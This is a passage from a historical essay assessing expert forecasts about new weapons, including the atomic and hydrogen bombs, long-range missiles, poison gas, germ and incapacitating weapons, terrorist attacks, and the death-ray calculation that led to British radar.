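Neutrons released near the surface of a lump of uranium tend to escape. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which enough neutrons stay inside to keep a chain reaction going. In 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb would need a few kilograms or many tons, and almost every forecast depended on the answer, because it determined whether an aircraft could carry the weapon and whether any country could produce enough material.

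Obtaining the material was the harder problem. In February 1939 Bohr argued that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. In April he told colleagues that a bomb "would take the entire efforts of a country", which he meant as a reason why nobody would build one. He was wrong about that, but roughly right about the scale of the task, which eventually cost the United States two billion dollars.

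Szilard was the most optimistic, but in March he thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August, which Szilard drafted, described a bomb carried into a port by boat. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson thought a power source had an even chance of working and a bomb a much lower one. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb, and Frederick Lindemann, who advised Winston Churchill and usually disagreed with Tizard, agreed with him on this. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, published a paper on critical mass after convincing himself that anyone was unlikely to separate enough uranium-235.

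These men would probably have been right about the war they were in if a bomb had needed tons of the rare isotope uranium-235. In the spring of 1940 Peierls and Frisch, both then at Birmingham, calculated that a bomb of pure uranium-235 would need only a few kilograms. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* forecast an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. The Hiroshima bomb was roughly fifteen times as powerful as that.

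*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that Frisch and Peierls also greatly underestimated the critical mass, although their analysis was fundamentally sound. The true mass was still small enough for an aircraft to carry and for a very large industrial effort to produce, so they were right that a bomb was feasible, though they made the job look easier than it was. It is hard to say whether a correct figure would have persuaded the British government as readily.

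Frisch and Peierls also wrote about strategy, though they said they were not competent to do so. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* quotes their description of the bomb as "practically irresistible". They thought that the number of civilians it would kill might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. This proved wrong, as had a similar assumption British admirals made about submarines in 1914. Britain consented to the attacks on Japan and then built its own atomic bombs. Frisch and Peierls were more accurate about defence. They saw no real protection except the threat of replying with the same weapon, which described the Cold War rather well and was close to what Baldwin had said about bombers in 1932.

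### The MAUD report and Admiral Leahy, 1941 to 1945

The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea of a uranium bomb. The committee opened its *MAUD report* of 1941 by admitting that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They became convinced as they worked, and concluded that an effective bomb was possible. Their initial doubts make this conclusion more credible than it would have been from a group of enthusiasts.

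American scientists were less certain. A report of 11 July 1941 from the National Academy of Sciences disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research. A draft of the British report reached him several days later and changed the outlook, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that explosive fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

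The physicist Arthur Compton made the best forecast of a date. In May 1941 he wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945", and the first test took place in July 1945. The forecast was less exact than it looks, because Compton was giving the earliest likely date. He allowed that luck might speed some things up but thought the work would more likely take longer. The bomb arrived at the early end of his range, probably because the government put much more into it than the "normal, high pressure development" he had assumed.

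The same community overestimated the German bomb program. Many physicists joined the project because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first, but the German work never came close to a weapon. Their fear was reasonable in 1939, when Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted to fission. Badash and colleagues conclude that the scientists overrated German science and technology, as the British Air Staff had overrated the German air force.

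Admiral William Leahy was the last prominent doubter. He had headed the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and by 1945 was chief of staff to the president. Harry Truman recalled in his memoirs that when he and Leahy heard about the project that April, Leahy called it the biggest fool thing the country had ever done. Speaking as an expert in explosives, he said the bomb would never go off.

By then, more than two years had passed since Fermi's reactor first worked, huge factories were producing material for the bombs, and only a full test was missing. Rutherford's doubts had followed from the best measurements of 1933, whereas Leahy's went against most of the evidence available in 1945. Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, and a lifetime of experience with them led him to judge the atomic bomb by the wrong comparison.

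### How soon would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

After the United States used atomic bombs, experts tried to predict when another country would have them. These forecasts test whether experts can predict when a weapon will arrive, and unusually, there are several for the same event. They don't belong in the hit rate, because it measures whether experts can foresee a new weapon and this one already existed.

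In June 1945 scientists led by James Franck at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, told the government in a report that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. In a 1946 essay, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that any of several determined countries would need about five years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty. In July 1948 the CIA judged that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

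| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | 1945 | 1948 or 1949 | None, or about a year too early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| CIA | 1948 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The CIA repeated its dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. The CIA had advantages over the other forecasters, since its forecast had the shortest horizon and it had intelligence to work with, but it had little information from inside the Soviet programme.

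The scientists mostly reasoned from their own experience. They had built a bomb in a few years without knowing whether it was possible, and a competitor would now know that it was. Groves relied more on what he thought the Soviet Union lacked, especially uranium ore and good industry. He was right that ore was scarce at first, but the Soviets found more, partly in the countries they occupied. Their spies in the American project probably also saved them a year or two. The Franck report did not factor in spying when it made its estimate, so some of its accuracy may have been luck.

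### The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile

The Soviet test led to a dispute in Washington over the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for an opinion from its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which included Fermi and Rabi. In its report of 30 October 1949, the committee advised against a crash programme, largely because such a weapon would have little use except to kill civilians on an enormous scale. But it also wrote that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

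The advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb but did not call it impossible, as opponents of a weapon have an obvious motive to do, and this makes their forecast more credible. Truman overruled them in January 1950. The United States set off a hydrogen device in November 1952, but it was the size of a building, and no aircraft could have carried it to a target. In the spring of 1954, about half a year before the end of the five years in the advisers' forecast, the country tested versions that could become usable bombs.

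The forecast came true, but the design the advisers had in mind in 1949 did not work. Calculations in 1950 showed that it was probably hopeless, and the programme recovered only because Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach in 1951. The advisers may have been lucky. But the word "imaginative" in their forecast may also mean that they expected new ideas to be needed, and they could reasonably expect effort to solve the problem without knowing how. A single forecast of slightly more than 50% is too little evidence to tell which. Fermi had now given two probabilities, ten per cent for the chain reaction and better than even for the hydrogen bomb. Both things happened, but two results are too few to judge anyone's calibration.

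In December 1945 Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city was impossible and would remain so for many years. He wanted Americans to leave it out of their thinking. The longest-range rocket in service during the war, the German V-2, could fly about 200 miles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew a missile with intercontinental range.

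The writer Arthur C. Clarke later used Bush's testimony as an example of experts losing their nerve. It was a worse forecast than Rutherford's, because the basic method already existed and needed no new physics. But Bush didn't say "never", and twelve years might count as many. The hydrogen bomb also removed part of the difficulty he saw, because a missile carrying a more powerful warhead could miss by miles and still destroy a city. Bush could hardly have counted on that in 1945. Since he gave no date, his defenders and critics can still argue over whether he was wrong. His advice is easier to criticise, because a government that ignored the missile for many years would have been badly unprepared for 1957.

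### What the cases prove

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on whether people will see advanced AI coming, both use Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers to argue against trusting confident dismissals. Ord makes the fairly modest claim that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but that their record isn't good enough to bet our lives on.

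Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with that conclusion but thinks the cases support it less well than they appear to. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea the very next morning, but adds in a footnote to his book that the timing is disputed and that Rutherford's pessimism provoked Szilard into looking. Fermi meant ten per cent by "remote possibility", which makes the phrase less of a blunder than it sounds. The evidence that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous for flying. He may have misremembered, or he may just have been venting his frustration in 1901.

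Readers who commented on Aird's essay disputed most of this. One argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard makes things worse for forecasters, since Rutherford could not have guessed that his dismissal would inspire the discovery. Aird partly conceded the point. Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether Fermi had estimated badly or only worded his estimate badly, because a listener can't tell whether to worry if experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent. That seems right, but a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did.

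A third objection was that any failed forecast can be excused, and that the famous ones are probably no more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. This objection has some merit. Rutherford was talking about accelerators, Fermi gave a number, and Bush said "many years", so a charitable enough reader could excuse all three forecasts.

Aird's stronger argument is about how people chose the cases. Suppose that experts have confidently dismissed 10,000 technologies. If they were wrong 1% of the time, there are 100 mistakes to choose from, and if they were wrong 99% of the time, there are 9,900. Someone looking for four will find them either way, so finding them is very little evidence of which error rate is closer to the truth.

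Some of the dismissals in the history of fission were correct, but they don't appear on lists of famous predictions. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston considered whether an atomic reaction might run out of control and detonate all the water on earth, and judged the possibility too remote to take seriously. At a meeting in April 1939 the Harvard physicist Wendell Furry called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". A week or so later, a New York Times reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles across. The experts were right to doubt these claims.

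Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that even hand-picked examples are informative if the set they come from is small. If history contains only about 100 really important technologies, and the atomic bomb and the aeroplane took almost everyone by surprise, then the chance that the next one will do the same is at least 2%. This is a good argument, but Kokotajlo is counting surprises among technologies that arrived, whereas Aird wants to know how often a dismissal turns out to be wrong. The 2% figure is compatible with almost any error rate among dismissals, because it leaves out the technologies that experts dismissed and that never arrived.

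Yudkowsky suggests that the bomb probably still felt fifty years away to people outside the secret project while Fermi's reactor was running. Aird answers that the project was unusually secret, and that British, German and Soviet officials knew more than this implies. Newspapers discussed uranium bombs throughout 1939, and Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known such weapons were conceivable. But they also find that most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build the bomb, if anyone did, so its completion within six years was still a surprise.

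Weinberger uses the same history to object to treating every development as equally possible. She points out that Rutherford spoke before fission was discovered, and that physicists who followed the field knew the science behind the bomb. The public was surprised because the government had kept the project secret.

She is right about the years after January 1939. Within weeks or months, physicists on several continents saw that a bomb was possible, and their remaining doubts were about the number of neutrons, the critical mass and the cost. She is less convincing about the years before. Fission shocked the people who followed the field most closely, and even Szilard had given up in December 1938. A well-informed physicist could have seen the bomb coming about six years ahead, but probably not seven.

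The sceptics had not shown that a bomb was impossible. Measurements of atomic masses had shown since the 1920s that nuclei held the energy, but Rutherford objected that no known process could extract it with a net gain in energy. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau was more careful. He said that nuclear energy looked unpromising with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau knew no more than Bohr or Einstein did, but he named the discovery that would change his mind, and it came less than five years later.

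## Poison gas and germ weapons

Physicists in the 1930s had to guess whether an atomic bomb was possible, but poison gas had already been used in war. Germany released it on a large scale at Ypres in April 1915, and other armies soon did the same. By the end of the First World War, gas had passed the first three steps of arrival. Forecasters had only to predict the fourth step, the effect gas would have once bombers could carry it to cities.

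### Gas raids and gas masks

Some forecasts were extreme. *Britain Guards Against Poison Gas*, a newspaper article of February 1938, repeated a claim by the inventor Thomas Edison that 20 aeroplanes loaded with gas could asphyxiate the people of a large city in three hours, even if they wore masks. Lord Halsbury, a lawyer who had written a novel about a future gas war, said that a single gas bomb on Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone between the Thames and Regent's Park. Airminded's *If war should come* reproduces picture captions from the period, including one that predicts a "headlong flight from the gas-contaminated cities". Of these forecasters, only Edison comes close to being an expert.

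Military writers tended to make the more modest forecast that armies would go on using gas. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936) made this forecast about nations in general. According to the article, campaigners had once convinced even wise men that nobody would use gas, but when war came, soldiers found that it worked, and the campaign had only delayed work on defences. The forecast included no date or specific countries, so almost any later use would make it right.

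British officials prepared for gas attacks without being sure they would come. *The Expected Attack* records that in 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed gas would make up a quarter of the weight of German bombs, but called the use of gas "problematical". Five of the eight handbooks the department issued in 1935 and 1936 dealt with gas. Government scientists had studied protection against gas for years, while ministers had been unwilling to pay for research on explosive and fire bombs. The public therefore heard most about the danger officials understood best, which people could also do something about themselves.

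By the end of 1937, British factories had made 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks. Grayzel (2022), in *Unveiling the Gas Mask*, describes the programme as a response to imagined threats and notes that the government also worked on designs for people who could not wear the standard mask. According to *Time*, Sir Samuel Hoare, the Home Secretary during the Munich crisis, later told Parliament that the government had distributed 38 million masks.

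The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1938) made the best-argued case against Halsbury's forecast, which he called "fantastic nonsense" in *A.R.P*, a book on air-raid precautions. He had helped his father design some of the first British gas masks in 1915 and had served on a cabinet committee on air defence. His main evidence was an accident in May 1928, when a tank of war gas burst in the Hamburg docks and the cloud drifted through a suburb without warning. It put 300 people in hospital, and ten of them died. Haldane estimated that the bombers needed to carry that much gas could have caused 600 casualties with high explosive, or perhaps 1,500 at the rates he had for Barcelona. He concluded that explosive bombs might be fifty times as deadly as gas bombs.

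The ratio of fifty was too high because Haldane's casualty rate for Barcelona was too high, as was the Home Office's. At the four or five deaths per ton that large British cities later suffered, the explosives would have killed six or seven times as many people as the gas did at Hamburg. One accident is also weak evidence, and Haldane admitted that a different wind would have made the accident much worse. But unlike Halsbury, he reasoned from a real case, and his conclusion would still hold with a much smaller ratio.

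### Why no air force gassed Europe's cities

No air force dropped gas on a European city between 1939 and 1945, so the forecasts about cities were wrong. The naval article of 1936 was right that nations would continue to use gas. Italy had used it against the Ethiopians in 1936 and Japan used it in China, as EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024) recounts. Historians have three main explanations for why no European city was gassed.

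One explanation for the limited use of gas in World War II is deterrence. President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first and threatened to retaliate if anyone else did. The New York Review of Books compares this policy to the later strategy for nuclear weapons. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point to cases that deterrence cannot explain. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, although Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been very effective there and Japan could not have replied in kind. They also ask why fear of retaliation would have prevented gas attacks but not fire-bombing or submarine attacks on merchant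 ships.

The second explanation is that gas was not very useful. Many professional soldiers disliked it because it drifted with the wind and because masks and protective clothing could defeat it. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War*, published midway through the war, argued that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans' own advance by contaminating ground they meant to cross. According to the article, gas might have helped Germany only in Britain, where Germany had not controlled the air since August 1940. Legro adds that Germany was short of raw materials and was winning without gas. A HistoryNet column similarly argues that Hitler would have gained no lasting advantage from a weapon his enemies could also make.

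Price and Tannenwald reject the idea that gas was useless, because military staffs assessed it favourably many times. They argue that laws and public disgust kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, which left them poorly prepared to use it. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a historian's blog, questions the explanation taught in schools, that nations became too moral to use gas. Moral scruples cannot explain Hitler's choice not to use gas in battle, since his government was murdering people with it in its camps.

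The cases where armies did use gas help test these explanations. Ethiopian and Chinese troops had little protection and could not retaliate. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty banning gas in war, but used gas anyway. These facts fit deterrence and military value much better than restraint. The Pacific islands are the best evidence for restraint, because the other two explanations don't work well there. In Europe, deterrence and poor military value probably mattered most, and restraint may have mattered earlier by keeping armies from building up their stocks.

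Britain's 38 million gas masks may also have mattered, since they would have made a gas raid less effective. But Haldane's argument against Halsbury was about unprotected people, and Germany's shortages were unrelated to British masks.

### Nerve agents, a German secret

While Allied experts worried about the gases of the previous war, German chemists found much deadlier ones. Gerhard Schrader discovered the first nerve agent, tabun, in 1936 while looking for insecticides. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), the German high command ordered a tabun factory in 1939, and it began operating in 1942. Germany eventually made thousands of tons of tabun.

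Allied governments learned what tabun was only when they captured German shells in the spring of 1945. The U.S. War Department's *Nerve Gas*, an item in a June 1942 intelligence bulletin, had mentioned "unconfirmed reports from various sources" of such a weapon. British and American intelligence missed several chances to recognise the evidence, partly because their analysts assumed that their own countries led the field. However, Allied experts feared the weapons they were thinking about themselves, and they overrated Germany's air force and its work on an atomic bomb.

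Nerve agents were a fairly clear failure of prediction, although the bulletin means the failure was not quite complete. They were the kind of surprise Rothenberg thought most likely, because an analyst working backward from what German generals wanted would not have looked in an insecticide laboratory.

Another HistoryNet article describes a meeting at which Hitler discussed tabun with Otto Ambros, the chemist responsible for the factory. Ambros reportedly told him that the Allies probably had such agents too. They had none and could not have retaliated in kind. If the account is right, Hitler was deterred partly by a false belief. About a year later, hundreds of thousands of Allied soldiers were crowded onto the beaches of Normandy, where nerve agents might have done terrible damage.

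Nerve agents passed the third step of arrival during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union stockpiled them. Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s. The fourth step doesn't apply, because nobody had forecast an effect. Nerve agents were also the last big surprise of this kind. Chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915. Most came to nothing and are now largely forgotten, and by the late 1980s the two superpowers stocked only three types of agent: nerve agents, blister agents such as mustard gas, and tear gas.

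### Drugs to disable a whole country

Some researchers hoped to use chemistry to make war less deadly. The 1949 US Army paper "Psychochemical Warfare: A New Concept of War" discussed compounds that would have the mental effects of nerve gas "but without the lethality", according to RealClearInvestigations' *Operation Delirium* (2018). Army doctors at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland spent the following decades testing LSD, BZ (which causes delirium) and other drugs on soldiers.

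Two French professors, Marcel Fetizon and Michel Magat, applied this idea to whole populations in their chapter on chemical weapons for *Unless Peace Comes*, a 1968 collection of scientists' forecasts edited by Nigel Calder. They expected drugs that produced "temporary mental disorder", which an attacker could use to make an entire country psychotic. Thangam (2026), in a review of the book for the US Army War College, says they assumed that medicine would keep advancing because governments would keep paying for it, and that the military use of its discoveries would follow.

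Medicine did advance, but the weapons did not follow. Thangam thinks that Fetizon and Magat underestimated the political will to stop the spread of poison gas. This is partly right, but the drugs had failed in other ways before any treaty banned them. BZ was the only incapacitating drug in the American arsenal, and the historian Susan Wright describes it as expensive and unreliable. Soldiers exposed to it might recover in a day or still be affected at the end of the week, according to Warrior Maven, and the US Army warned that it could also incapacitate police, firefighters and medical staff. BZ weapons never reached a battlefield. The army destroyed its stock between 1988 and 1990, several years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned chemical weapons altogether, took effect in 1997. American governments had defied international criticism by using tear gas and herbicides in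 Vietnam, so disapproval alone probably doesn't explain why they never used BZ.

The main difficulty was controlling the dose. An anaesthetist adjusts a drug for each patient and watches their breathing, but people exposed to a weapon take in very different amounts, and some are old, young or ill. In October 2002 Russian forces released a sedating gas in a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas, even though it was used in only one building and rescuers were outside. A similar death rate across a country would be a massacre, the opposite of what advocates of these drugs had promised.

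Interest in such weapons has not disappeared. In December 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a decision against police use of airborne drugs that act on the nervous system. The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* gives the vote as 85 to 10 and attributes the decision partly to concerns that Russia and Iran were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 98% of declared chemical weapons, according to the body that oversees the treaty, OPCW (2021). Fetizon and Magat's forecast has still not come true after more than fifty years.

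### Germ weapons, dismissed and then feared

Experts disagreed more about germs than about gas. In a 1933 review, Major Leon Fox, head of the medical section of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, judged germ warfare more theoretical than practical because it was difficult to produce and store enough living material. He also argued that modern sanitation had removed the danger, according to *Medical Aspects of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a US Army textbook. Japan was already developing germ weapons when he wrote the review.

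Britain's Bacteriological Warfare Sub-Committee thought a deliberate germ attack unlikely, but expected ordinary disease to spread if bombs wrecked water and sewage systems. It was right about Germany, which never made a germ attack on Britain.

In 1942, Theodor Rosebury and Elvin Kabat, scientists at Columbia University, gave the best-known early warning. Working with a colleague, they surveyed known diseases for the American government and concluded that germ warfare was feasible and that the country should prepare for it. Their paper remained secret until 1947. By the time they wrote it, Japanese forces had already spread plague in Chinese cities, so in one sense the warning was late. The United States began its own programme soon afterwards, and Rosebury went to work for it.

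Fox was wrong about the first three steps. Japan had built and used germ weapons within a decade of his article, and the United States and the Soviet Union later produced them in quantity. He was closer to right about their military value. Japan's attacks killed large numbers of Chinese civilians, though estimates vary enormously. The attacks did not decide any campaign, and they reportedly infected some of Japan's own soldiers. No country has used germ weapons on a large scale in a war since, so it is still uncertain whether they would have worked as Rosebury and Kabat feared.

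### A synthetic germ by 1979, and ethnic weapons

In June 1969 a senior Pentagon research official, Donald MacArthur, told a House subcommittee that a new kind of germ might be possible within five to ten years. He said eminent biologists believed scientists could make an agent that did not exist in nature and to which nobody would have natural immunity. A small group of experts thought a research programme to test the idea would take about five years and cost $10 million.

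This was a better forecast than most, because it gave a time frame and was clearly about what would be possible rather than what anyone would do. The science moved quickly at first, and researchers learned to combine genes from different organisms in the early 1970s. But by 1979, MacArthur's latest date, nobody is known to have made the agent he described. American scientists assembled a working virus from chemical ingredients in 2002, but it was a copy of a natural one. His defenders could reply that the United States never ran the programme. President Nixon gave up germ weapons five months after the testimony, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

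Wright finds Nixon's precise reasons for giving up germ weapons obscure. She suggests that he partly satisfied his critics by giving up the weapons with the least military utility, while keeping the option to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On this reading, the US government did not think it was losing much, even though its germ weapons programme was one of the most advanced.

In "Ethnic Weapons," published in the US Army journal *Military Review* in November 1970, the Swedish geneticist Carl Larson suggested that inherited differences between populations might someday allow a weapon to harm one group and largely spare another. Nobody has demonstrated such a weapon. Geneticists have since found that most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, so such a weapon would probably spare many of its intended victims and harm many other people. At least one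 government seems to have been interested in such weapons. Witnesses told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that scientists working for the apartheid government had tried to find a way to reduce black people's fertility, apparently without success.

### The 1972 ban and the Soviet programme

In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The convention had no system of inspections. This seemed less dangerous to people who thought that germ weapons had little military use and that no country would try hard to cheat.

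Within a couple of years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed germ weapons under the cover of civilian research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty.

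Baldwin argued in 1932 that no promise would stop a country from using a weapon it needed. The Soviet programme partly supports his argument, because the government broke its promise not to build germ weapons but never used them in a war. Experts underestimated the size of the programme, although by then it was well known that germ weapons were possible.

The forecasts about state weapons score as follows on the steps of arrival:

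| Forecast | Possible | Built | Fielded | Effect as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas raids would devastate European cities (1920s and 1930s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germ weapons are feasible in war (Rosebury and Kabat, 1942) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Drugs could disable a whole country (Fetizon and Magat, 1968) | Doubtful without many deaths | Only weaker versions | No | No |
| A synthetic germ within five to ten years (MacArthur, 1969) | Not shown by 1979 | No known case | No | No |
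| Ethnic weapons (Larson, 1970) | Not shown | No | No | No |

Halsbury's forecast about a single bomb would fail even the first step, so the top row makes the more extreme forecasts of gas raids look more accurate than they were. MacArthur forecast only the first step, and the other columns show how far the weapon itself has developed.

### Terrorists with gas and germs

By the 1990s many experts were more worried about terrorists than about governments. They were predicting who would use a weapon, which takes a different skill from predicting whether it could exist. The same is true of predicting when the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

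The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gave experts good reason to worry. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. An earlier attack in Matsumoto had killed eight. The cult had also tried several times to attack people with germs, but as far as investigators could tell, these attempts harmed nobody. One could see Aum as proof either that terrorists could make such weapons or that even a rich, well-staffed group could not make them work well.

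In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. Senior officials in Washington feared that al-Qaeda had germ weapons, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the government's biodefence programme. The only fatal germ attack of the period therefore probably came from a man with years of training and access to a government laboratory.

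In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which 85 experts on weapons and national security estimated the chances of several kinds of attack somewhere in the world within five and ten years. On average, they put the ten-year chance of a major chemical attack at about 30%, a major biological attack at about 33%, a nuclear attack at about 29%, and an attack with radioactive material at about 40%.

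The survey's answers hold up better than its reputation for alarmism would suggest. If the four probabilities were right, about 1.3 of the four kinds of attack should have happened by mid-2015, and one did. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and by the American count more than 1,400. By most accounts the Syrian government was responsible, so anyone who reads the survey as a forecast about terrorists would score it zero out of four. Four events prove little either way, but the score clearly depends on how the question is worded.

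In its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted decisively. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No attack of the kind it described happened by the deadline. The chemical attack on Ghouta fell within the period, but it was not a terrorist attack in the commission's sense.

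It is hard to believe that the warning worked, though the word "unless" allows for that possibility. In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its preparations for a rapid response to a biological attack. That grade measures response rather than prevention, but it hardly suggests that governments had acted as urgently as the commission wanted. The forecast also looks too high compared with the record up to 2008.

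The wars in Iraq and Syria produced more attacks but few deaths from the chemicals themselves. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's work against the network, recalled that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. Its successor, Islamic State, ruled more people at its height than live in New York City and could tax them freely. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but at lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War. The Syrian government was a more dangerous user of chemical weapons. Inspectors had overseen the destruction of its declared stocks by 2016, but Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria* reports that chemical attacks in the country continued.

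Other plots got less far. Police arrested men suspected of trying to make the poison ricin in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, and none of them managed to use it. Terrorists generally prefer methods that are easy and reliable. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, nearly ten times as many as the anthrax letters had killed.

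Measured by the steps of arrival, terrorist chemical weapons were possible, and several groups built and used them, but none caused deaths on the scale that experts had feared. Terrorist germ weapons have hardly got past the second step, being built, leaving aside Ivins, who was a government scientist. How reassuring this record is depends on how many serious attempts it contains. Only Aum, al-Qaeda with its Iraqi branch, and Islamic State had anything like the money, people and determination required. If each of the three had had a one in three chance of causing mass deaths, there would still have been about a 30% chance that all of them failed.

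## Death rays, particle beams and lasers

Forecasters of gas and germ warfare could point to existing poisons and diseases, but the death ray was only an idea and remained one for most of a century. In 1924 the English inventor Harry Grindell Matthews claimed to have a ray that could stop an engine from a distance and might bring down aeroplanes. He never convinced the British government that it worked.

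In 1934 Nikola Tesla, the engineer famous for his work on alternating current, described a rival weapon that would use electrical repulsion to fire tiny particles out of a vacuum chamber. He said it was not a ray, since particles could carry trillions of times more energy to a small, distant spot. He promised that it would bring down 10,000 aeroplanes at a distance of 200 miles. Tesla was an expert on electricity, so his claim belongs among expert forecasts, but he never showed anyone a working model. In 1957 the National Inventors Council, an American body that collected ideas for the armed forces, still had a death ray on its list of wanted inventions.

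### How a sum about a fever led to radar

Inventors regularly offered death rays to the British Air Ministry, which promised £1,000 to anyone whose ray could kill a sheep at 100 yards. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, nobody managed it. The ministry's director of research, H. E. Wimperis, still wanted a scientific answer, and on 14 October 1934 he raised the question over lunch with the physiologist A. V. Hill. According to Van der Kloot's *AV Hill and the Death Ray*, Hill suggested that radio scientists calculate how much power it would take to boil a kilogram of water at various distances.

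The job went to Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station near Slough, and he passed it to his assistant Arnold Wilkins. Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins* describes a note requesting the radio power needed to heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 km. The note did not mention a weapon, but Wilkins guessed that the water stood for an airman's blood and the temperature for a fever.

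Watson-Watt's reply to the ministry, as given by Radar Pages, used different figures. He treated the airman as 75 kg of water, 600 metres away, with one square metre exposed to the beam and absorbing all the energy that hit it. Warming that much water by 2°C takes about 630,000 joules. Doing so in ten minutes requires about 1,050 watts on that square metre.

A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere. At a radius of 600 metres, the sphere has an area of about 4.5 million square metres, so the transmitter would need about 4.7 billion watts. *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999) gives a figure of about 5 billion. Watson-Watt allowed for an aerial that concentrated the power about 160 times in the airman's direction, but the transmitter would still have needed 30 million watts, about 3,000 times the 10,000 watts that the BBC's short-wave transmitter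 at Daventry radiated.

The ray would have given an airman a mild fever, and only if he sat still for ten minutes in an aircraft not made of metal, because metal would have shielded him. Austin adds that the ray's operators would have been in more danger than their target.

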